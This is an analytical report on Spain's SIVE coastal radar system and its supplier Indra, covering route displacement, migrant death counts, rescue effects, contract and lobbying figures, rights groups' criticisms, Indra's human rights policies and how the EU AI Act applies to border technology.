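Surveillance makes interception more likely, but it deters people only if expulsion is likely to follow. A migrant's chance of being sent back is the chance of interception multiplied by the chance of expulsion once intercepted. Suppose better radar raises the chance of interception from 50% to 90%. If Spain expels 10% of the people it intercepts, the chance of being sent back rises from 5% to 9%. If Spain expels 90%, that chance rises from 45% to 81%.

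Migration Information Source described a similar contrast in 2007. Moroccans could expect to be returned promptly, but migrants from south of the Sahara mostly could not, because Morocco rarely took them back and Spain had to release anyone it could not expel within 40 days.

Godenau and López-Sala, in *Migration and Borders*, treat surveillance technology as one layer of deterrence, along with patrols off Africa, readmission agreements and EU operations. They argue that Spain shows deterrence is possible, contrary to the common claim that border controls never work, but that it normally comes at the expense of other destinations and of the migrants, who face higher costs and risks. Their evidence is that interceptions are few compared with the number of Africans who might want to move. This is weak support, because most people who could earn more abroad never try to leave, however strict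 the border controls are.

Those layers depend on agencies working together. In *Hardwiring the frontier?*, Andersson (2015) studied three technologies meant to encourage this: the Seahorse satellite network between European and African forces, the fences at Ceuta and Melilla, and EUROSUR. Andersson concluded that the technologies had done less to halt migration than to create new relationships between agencies, which both cooperated and competed through them. This fits the Ceuta control room, where a sighting in Moroccan waters was of little use for border control unless a Moroccan patrol answered the call.

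### Did SIVE push people towards the Canaries?

Critics of SIVE often argue that it closed the Strait and shifted crossings to the Canary Islands, which made the voyage longer and led to more deaths.

The figures appear to show crossings shifting to the Canaries. According to Migration Information Source, the islands' share of all interceptions rose from 12% to 59% in the two years after SIVE began on the mainland. Within Fuerteventura, arrivals moved away from the south, where the first stations were. Carling's *Unauthorized migration from Africa to Spain* (2007) also found that the Strait of Gibraltar had lost much of its importance as a crossing point.

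The dates are a problem, though, because mainland interceptions peaked at 17,000 in 2000 and the Canaries overtook the mainland in 2002, but SIVE entered service only that August. The two-year rise is therefore probably measured from the start of the programme, not from when the first station began working. Before August 2002, smugglers may have reacted to extra patrols or to news of the plan, but not to being detected by the radars.

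Lanzarote suddenly received a third of all boat migrants in the summer of 2001, which observers attributed to SIVE on neighbouring Fuerteventura. But sources date the Fuerteventura stations later, to 2002 (Migration Information Source) or 2004 (the Guardia Civil, according to Bellio and colleagues).

The 2006 surge is even harder to attribute to SIVE in the Strait. Interceptions in the Canaries were between 9,000 and 10,000 a year from 2002 to 2004, fell below 5,000 in 2005, then jumped to 31,000 in 2006. The jump came mainly from boats leaving Mauritania and Senegal, far south of the earlier departure points. Migration Information Source linked such changes more to controls along the African coast than to the prospect that Spain would catch and return migrants.

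Fill (2025), in *Digital Patrolling*, cites a calculation by an Andalusian human rights association that the rise in the Canaries in 2005–2007 was almost as large as the fall in Cádiz in 2002–2005. The similar totals do not show that the same people, or even the same smugglers, had changed route.

Godenau and López-Sala describe how the Canaries route collapsed and crossings returned to the Mediterranean from 2008, when SIVE already covered the whole Andalusian coast. By then Spain had agreed with West African governments on patrols and the return of migrants, and its economic crisis had made it less attractive to workers.

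Moroccan enforcement mattered too. A senior guard in Algeciras told Fisher that crossings depended on whether the Moroccan king was happy with the EU, and blamed Moroccan guards for the arrival of 1,200 people in 72 hours. This is one officer's opinion, but policing in Mauritania seems to have had a similar effect more recently. e-mc2.gr's *More than 3,000 migrants died trying to reach Spain in 2025* (2025) attributes much of that year's fall in arrivals to tighter controls there after a €210 million deal with the EU. Meanwhile, Caminando Fronteras' *Monitoring the Right to Life* (2026) reports a significant increase in attempts to cross the Strait, where SIVE has been running longest.

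SIVE probably moved some crossings, particularly between neighbouring stretches of coast. The evidence that it caused the large shifts between the Strait and the Canaries is much weaker.

### Longer voyages and the death counts

The Canaries route is longer than the Strait route. The Strait is about 14 km wide, while Fuerteventura is 120 km from Africa, or about 20 hours by boat in good weather, and some journeys to the islands take up to 12 days. The longer route is not necessarily deadlier, since the Strait has dangerous currents, but a boat whose engine fails in the Atlantic can drift for weeks, and one heading for the Canaries turned up off Barbados.

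Researchers disagreed early on about the effect on deaths. Spijkerboer (2007), in *The Human Costs of Border Control*, concluded that tighter control was increasing the number of deaths. Carling attributed the increase to more attempts, and found that the risk per attempt was constant or slightly falling. If Carling was right, either the new routes were no deadlier than the old ones or something else, such as more rescues, offset the extra danger. Nobody had a reliable count of attempts, so the estimate of risk was uncertain.

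Fill contrasts Carling's conclusion with later death totals, including 2,126 deaths in 2021. These totals cannot establish the level of risk without the number of people who set out. They are also disputed, as figures for the Canaries route from the University of Oxford (2025) show.

| Year | Deaths recorded by IOM | Deaths recorded by Caminando Fronteras |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 877 | 1,832 |
| 2021 | 1,126 | 3,939 |
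| 2024 | 1,142 | 9,757 |

The International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency, counts deaths in incidents it can document, so its figures are best read as a minimum. Caminando Fronteras, a Spanish NGO, also hears from people on boats and from relatives of the missing, so it can include boats that vanish without a trace, but its totals are harder for outsiders to check. For 2024, the estimated risk differs by a factor of about eight depending on which source is used.

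IOM began counting deaths in 2014, and Caminando Fronteras began counting them on this route in 2015. SIVE had reached the main islands by 2008, so neither count can show whether the system's arrival made deaths more common.

### Does earlier detection speed up rescue?

Spanish governments have defended SIVE as a way to rescue people as well as to stop them. The Guardia Civil added search and rescue to the system's stated aims as more migrants arrived in the early 2000s, and Indra has advertised its use in emergencies.

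A radar track or camera picture from SIVE can spare rescuers most of the search for a drifting boat. If a boat drifts at two knots in an unknown direction, the search area grows from about 43 square kilometres after one hour to about 1,550 after six. Migration Information Source, although critical of SIVE in other respects, considered it clear that the system had saved lives.

SIVE can only do this near the coast. At the usual speed, a boat takes 20 hours to cross to Fuerteventura, spending more than 16 of them out of range and a little over three within 20 km of the island. While it is out of range, rescue depends on ships, aircraft and phone calls.

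The few available figures suggest that SIVE has played a modest role. Fill, citing the EU rights agency FRA's report *Fundamental rights at Europe's southern sea borders* (2013), says SIVE was responsible for one-sixth of rescue operations in 2011. Bellio and colleagues report a Guardia Civil estimate that about 75% of its alerts about small boats on the Atlantic route come from NGOs. They also cite an official count of 303 vessels detected by SIVE across Spain in 2018, including boats with no migrants on board. Even if each had carried 100 migrants, they would have accounted for only about half of that year's 64,000 arrivals.

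These figures do not measure how much time SIVE saves. SIVE may find a boat after an NGO raises the alarm, so both may contribute to the same rescue. A fair comparison would measure the time from first alert to rescue with and without a SIVE track, for boats in similar weather and at similar distances.

### What the opening dates could reveal

SIVE's stations opened at different times, which allows a stronger test of its effects. A researcher could compare the change in arrivals on a coast that had just received a station with the change on a coast that did not yet have one. This would remove influences common to both, such as a recession or a new agreement with Morocco.

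Comparing the two coasts overstates the system's effect if smugglers move from one to the other. For example, arrivals might fall from 1,000 to 400 on the newly watched coast and rise from 500 to 900 on its neighbour. Subtracting one change from the other would give an apparent effect of 1,000 fewer arrivals, although the total fell by only 200. The study would need to include more distant coasts and add up arrivals across all the routes smugglers might use.

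Better detection also increases the share of arrivals that are recorded. If the Guardia Civil recorded 60% of 1,000 arrivals before a station opened and 90% of 700 afterwards, the official count would rise from 600 to 630 while actual arrivals fell by 30%. To measure a station's effect on arrivals, researchers would therefore need evidence of undetected landings, such as abandoned boats, as well as the station's exact opening date and operating logs.

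The Guardia Civil should hold much of this information. Civil society groups and the Spanish government's delegation in the Canaries have asked it for a "concrete, clear and forceful" report on how well SIVE works. As of 2022, Fill knew of no official reply.

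## Criticism from rights groups and Indra's replies

Rights groups and journalists have put questions to both Indra and the Guardia Civil. They accuse the border industry of profiting from migration control and lobbying for more of it, working out of public view, and helping states harm migrants. They name Indra and give figures when they criticize the industry's profits, but most of their criticism of secrecy and harm concerns the European border system as a whole. The only specific allegation of harm against Indra, over coastal surveillance in Tunisia, has very little evidence to support it.

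### Profit and influence

porCausa, a Spanish foundation for research and journalism on migration, has counted the government's published migration-control contracts three times. Statewatch's *New report provides an "x-ray" of the public funding and private companies* (2017) summarises the first count. The second is porCausa's *The Migration Control Industry 2* (2020), and the third, made with a Spanish newspaper, is El Confidencial's *Borders Inc*.

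| Count | Period | Contracts | Total value | Indra's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2007–2017 | 943 | €610 million | €125 million, together with the builders Dragados and Ferrovial |
| 2020 | 2014–2019 | 1,677 | €660.7 million | Fifth-largest recipient |
| 2022 | January 2014 to April 2022 | 2,795 | €981.8 million | 58 contracts |

In the 2017 count, SIVE accounted for €188.7 million, almost a third of the money. porCausa (2018) listed Indra first among ten companies that had together received over half of the total. If Indra was the largest of the three firms that shared the €125 million, it received at least €42 million over the decade.

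The 2020 ranking doesn't state how much Indra received, but the other figures set an upper limit. The ten leading companies received 64.8% of the money, or about €428 million. Babcock, which flies rescue aircraft, had a single contract worth €217.8 million, so the other nine shared at most €210 million. Three of those nine ranked above Indra, so Indra received at most a quarter of that, about €53 million over six years. That is less than €9 million a year for a company with revenue in the billions. On these figures, the Spanish government's published contracts were a very small part of Indra's business, although porCausa calls border militarisation part of the company's core business.

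porCausa's totals are rough. It left out secret contracts and subsidies, which makes the totals too low, but it also counted sea rescue and SIVE's work against drug smuggling as migration control. Babcock's contract, which it counted this way, is a third of the 2020 total.

In the third count, 45 of Indra's 58 contracts (78%) had no public tender, compared with about 60% for all companies. Spanish law allows direct awards for small contracts, and a buyer may also award work directly when only one supplier can do it, as can happen with maintenance of a company's own equipment. The values of the 45 contracts would show which explanation fits. Several records also listed Indra, which has more than 52,000 employees, as a small or medium-sized enterprise, a status that can help a bidder. Indra told El Confidencial that it does not bid as one and referred the question to the contracting authority,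 adding, "We understand that this is an error".

The Interior Ministry went further and denied having contracted Indra "in the migratory field". This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's contracts with Indra for SIVE stations and airport gates, unless it classes both as general policing.

porCausa found 25 former senior officials who hold or have held leading posts at Indra, though elsewhere the same study gives the figure as at least 29. It also cites Indra's lobbying expenditure of almost €1 million in 2019 and its vice-presidency on the board of the European Organisation for Security, an industry lobby. Some of these links exist because the state is a shareholder in Indra and has a say in who sits on the company's board. The links are good evidence of access, but evidence that access changed a policy or a contract is missing. According to Statewatch, porCausa acknowledged in 2017 that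 it had been unable to prove its hypothesis of "regulatory or political capture".

The Transnational Institute, a research and campaign group in Amsterdam, has less to say about Indra. Its report *Border Labs* (Akkerman, 2026) examines the role of universities in EU-funded border research. Among projects involving the universities most active in the field, Akkerman counted six with Indra, compared with 17 each for Leonardo, Thales and the German research institute Fraunhofer. Indra also worked with universities on Ocean2020, a naval drone project that received €35.5 million in EU defence research money. Akkerman notes that the project's results could also be used for border security, but does not accuse Indra of a particular abuse in either case.

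### Secrecy

Researchers for AlgorithmWatch's *No Access to Border Tech* spent 18 months trying to obtain documents on EU-funded border projects. The EU's Research Executive Agency, which manages the grants, limited them to ten documents per project, and once treated requests about several projects as one, which left three documents for each. The agency released the grant agreement for one project, NESTOR, with 170 pages redacted. AlgorithmWatch also found that only one border security proposal had ever failed the EU's ethics review. It failed because of its possible military uses, while other proposals that listed military bodies as future users had passed.

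AlgorithmWatch does not name Indra, and the research programmes it studied began after the one that funded PERSEUS and ABC4EU. Its complaint still applies to those two projects because their final reports omit detection and error rates. AlgorithmWatch also concludes that many of the tools do not work as intended, which is harder to assess, partly because the agency withheld much of the evidence.

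The Spanish government's secrecy affects Indra more directly. The Interior Ministry often marks border contracts as confidential on national security grounds. The ministry, not Indra, refused to give El Confidencial the specifications of the SIVE contracts.

### Harm to people

The most serious charge is that surveillance helps states carry out pushbacks, in which they turn people away without letting them ask for asylum. Statewatch's *Border security with drones and databases* argues that European governments withdrew rescue ships from the Mediterranean while adding drones and aircraft, so they could watch the boats and leave Libya, Tunisia or Egypt to intercept them. Passengers taken back this way never reach an EU country where they could claim asylum.

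Statewatch describes the whole border system and does not mention Indra. The closest parallel in SIVE is the Ceuta control room's practice of alerting Moroccan forces, which could block access to asylum. A detection that led to a Spanish rescue could instead give people a chance to claim asylum.

Statewatch's objection to mass data collection applies to airport gates and the EES much more than to SIVE, which records boats rather than faces and fingerprints. The criticism that surveillance makes migrants' journeys longer and deadlier also applies to SIVE, though the evidence on whether it shifts their routes is mixed.

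A supplier's responsibility for such harm depends on its role. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international standard, distinguish between harm that a company causes, harm to which it contributes, and harm linked to its products through a customer. In the last case, the company should use its influence over the customer but does not have to compensate the victims. A United Nations (2020) working group found that security companies are sometimes directly responsible for abuses of migrants, especially in detention, and sometimes complicit in abuses by border authorities. Selling a radar to the Guardia Civil would normally link a company to abuses only through its customer, if at all.

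Indra has carried out border surveillance itself at least once. Shephard Media's *Indra wins Frontex service contract* describes an Indra surveillance aircraft off southern Italy that tracked boats involved in "immigrant trafficking", supported rescues, and sent information in real time to the Italian authorities and Frontex. A company in that role has more reason to ask what happens to the people it finds.

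### The Tunisia allegation

Digit36's *EU pays for surveillance in Gulf of Tunis* (28 June 2020) alleges that Indra installed a vessel-tracking and coastal surveillance system for Tunisia that monitored migrants. The article is about a system called ISMariS, which the EU paid for from its trust fund for Africa. Italy's Interior Ministry carried out the project. Human rights groups objected that such help allows North African coastguards to take people back before they reach Europe.

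Digit36 wrote that it was "unclear" which company had built ISMariS. It mentioned Indra only as one of four large European companies that sell similar systems, along with Airbus, Leonardo and Thales, and considered Leonardo the more likely supplier because Italy was managing the project. ICMPD's *Briefing Dossier on European Union's Support to the Integrated Coastal Surveillance System*, a confidential feasibility study dated 22 November 2019 that later became public, supports the claim about Italy's role. It identifies the Italian ministry and ICMPD, a migration policy organisation based in Vienna, as joint managers of the maritime surveillance project.

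The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an organisation that asks companies to answer allegations of abuse, published a shortened copy of Digit36's article that kept Indra's name but omitted the sentence about the unknown builder, which made the claim sound firmer. It then put the allegation to Indra and recorded the result in an entry titled *Indra reportedly provides monitoring systems for EU migration surveillance*. The entry does not date the request, but it belongs to the research for a briefing of 28 September 2022, for which the Centre had approached companies that July.

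Indra did not respond. This was a failure of transparency, because the company could easily have denied involvement if it had no part in the project. Its silence does not confirm the allegation, however, and the cited article contains no contract award or delivery record that would confirm it.

### What Indra told the Resource Centre

The July 2022 request also included a general survey. Its questions, listed in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *MENA* (2022), covered sales for border control in the Middle East and North Africa, checks on human rights risks, and consultation with migrants. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Scrutinising migration surveillance* (2022), five of 24 companies answered (Airbus, Cellebrite, G4S, IrisGuard and Thales), but Indra did not.

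In May 2024 the Centre asked 23 of the same companies again and gave them three weeks. This time Indra was one of five to answer, with Airbus, G4S, Leonardo and Sony. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Keeping watch* counts Indra's among the more specific replies. The second survey invited comment on allegations from September 2022 onwards, so it did not reopen the one about Tunisia. (A year later Indra did not respond to a different inquiry, about weapons reaching Sudan, as recorded in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indra did not respond* (2025).)

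Indra said in 2024 that its surveillance systems identify criminal behaviour or threats to infrastructure, not individuals. This is narrowly true of a coastal radar, which cannot tell who is on a boat, but the people on board are often the reason for the surveillance. When Indra announced SIVE contracts in Huelva and Gran Canaria, the stated purpose was to reduce illegal immigration from North Africa and control drug trafficking, according to elEconomista's *Indra se adjudica 3 contratos de vigilancia en Huelva y Gran Canaria* (2006). Smuggling people is a crime, but entering Spain without permission is not a crime in itself, so "criminal behaviour" does not describe what most passengers are doing. Indra's airport gates, meanwhile, are designed to identify individuals.

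Indra also said that it sells defence and surveillance products only to customers who meet the Spanish government's requirements. The government would refuse an export licence for defence material that could serve serious human rights violations, and licences come with documents on the end use and the end user. These rules provide a safeguard for sales to governments in North Africa, but they do not cover SIVE, because a sale to Spain's own police is not an export. They also do little for sales to Portugal, Romania or Latvia, since most civilian goods with possible military uses can move within the EU without an export licence. The Spanish state, which grants the licences, is also Indra's largest shareholder.

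Indra replied that naming its clients could breach confidentiality agreements. Some contracts surely contain such clauses, but Indra has named coastal surveillance customers when doing so helped to sell the product, as in a company text carried by DefenceTalk. Indra could also have answered as Airbus did, which confirmed to the Centre that it had supplied border surveillance in the region but did not name its customers.

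### How Indra decides that a country is risky

Indra told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that it treats a country as high-risk if any of these applies:

- it scores 36 or less on the Corruption Perceptions Index, where 100 is cleanest
- Spanish or EU rules class it as a tax haven
- it scores six or more on the OECD's scale of credit risk, which runs from 0 to 7
- it is under a general, defence or dual-use embargo by the EU, UN or US

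On this basis Indra listed Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Sudan, Syria, Türkiye and Yemen. Neither Tunisia nor Morocco was on the list.

Morocco's absence is consistent with the criteria. The country scored 38 in the 2023 corruption index, the latest edition when Indra replied. Its 2024 score was 37, one point above the threshold. It was not under an embargo or on either tax list, and its credit was fairly good.

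Tunisia's case is less clear. Its corruption scores of 40 and 39 were also above the threshold, and it was not under an embargo or on a tax list. But rating agencies considered its government at serious risk of default in 2023 and 2024, so it probably scored at least six on the OECD scale. If it did, Tunisia should have been on the list under Indra's own rule.

Indra's assessment of Egypt is more clearly inconsistent. The company said that Egypt, where it has a permanent presence, generated no country-risk alert, although the country scored 35 in the 2023 corruption index and 30 in the next edition.

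Even if Indra applied the criteria perfectly, they would mostly protect the company from bribery, unpaid bills and sanctions. None of them measures whether a coastguard beats the people it intercepts, leaves them in the desert or refuses to let them claim asylum. Corruption and repression often go together, so the criteria will flag some abusive governments, but a solvent country with moderate corruption could expel thousands of refugees without triggering an alert.

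### What Indra's policies leave out

Indra's *Human Rights Policy* (2023) commits the company to human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm linked to its business. It also commits Indra to "progressing towards measuring" how its technology affects people's rights, a cautious promise for a company that had been selling border surveillance for about two decades. The policy mentions migrants only as workers.

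Indra's *Informe de Sostenibilidad 2025* (2026), its latest sustainability report, has the same gap. Indra says its human rights policy covers affected communities, but it concluded in its assessment for 2025 that they were not a material topic. Its list of human rights impacts includes workplace accidents, the pay gap, suppliers' labour abuses, unsafe products and data breaches, but does not mention people whom customers watch with Indra's equipment.

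A more promising change is that Indra's bid assessments now include the risk that a customer will misuse its technology. A supplier has the most influence at the bidding stage. The number of bids Indra has altered or refused for this reason would show whether the check matters. Indra is also adapting its procedures to the EU's directive on corporate due diligence, but this will not necessarily fill the gap, because the directive covers the distribution of a company's products and not how buyers use them.

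Indra is also unlikely to hear about such harm from the people it consults. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre found that Indra engages with government bodies and the UN but not with vulnerable communities or their legitimate representatives. Indra told the Centre that it considers risks to vulnerable groups. On its *Human rights* web page, it identifies the most vulnerable as women and people with disabilities. It also says there that anyone can complain through its Direct Channel, though someone pulled back to Morocco at night is unlikely to know which company made the radar.

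### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates border technology only where the software counts as artificial intelligence. Radar software that follows fixed rules to turn echoes into tracks probably does not qualify. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, including systems that border authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people, or to assess the risk a person poses. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, document accuracy, keep logs and allow for human oversight.

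The EU's AI Act is more permissive at borders than elsewhere. Akkerman cites researchers who concluded that some live facial recognition would probably be illegal in a public place but only classed as high-risk in border control. The high-risk category excludes checks of travel documents, so a gate that only compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph would probably avoid most of the duties on high-risk systems.

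It is unclear whether software that detects boats is high-risk. The category refers to people, so software that sorts vessels by outline and speed, as Escribano's Perseo reportedly does, could fall outside it. The category could also reasonably be read to cover such software, because the authorities look for dinghies to find their passengers. Software that picks out human shapes or counts heads on an infrared image would fit the category much more clearly.

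The AI Act's high-risk duties for border uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a supplier does not have to give the Guardia Civil the accuracy figures that the Act will require, even if its boat-recognition software is clearly high-risk.
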